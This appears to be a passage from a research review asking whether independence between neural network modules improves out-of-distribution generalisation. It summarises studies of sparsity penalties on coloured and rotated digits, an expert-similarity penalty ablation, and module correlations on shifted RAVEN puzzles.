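To test whether independence between modules causes better generalisation, researchers would have to vary how much the modules depend on one another, hold everything else constant, and measure accuracy on shifted data. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) did part of this in a short preliminary study, *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*. They added penalties that encourage each feature in a network to feed only a few features in the next layer, and that remove features with little use across the different training sets.

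One test used coloured digits whose colour hinted at the right answer in training but at the wrong one in testing. The penalties raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2 to 38.2 per cent. Without the penalties, replacing ordinary training with a method that looks for relations that hold across all the training sets gave 67.7 per cent, and adding the penalties to that method raised accuracy to 71.9 per cent. On rotated digits, the penalties added at most one percentage point. The gains were consistent but small. The study does not report how independent the resulting parts were, and the penalties also removed connections, which can improve accuracy for reasons other than independence.

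Accuracy dropped when Nguyen and colleagues removed MESSI's penalty on similar experts. This is more direct evidence on whether independent modules generalise better, but the penalty may have changed what the experts learned as well as how similar they were.

Gendron and colleagues' results on shifted RAVEN puzzles show that a network can fail without any measured loss of independence between its modules. However, the modules were already strongly correlated on familiar puzzles, so their independence could fall only a little further.
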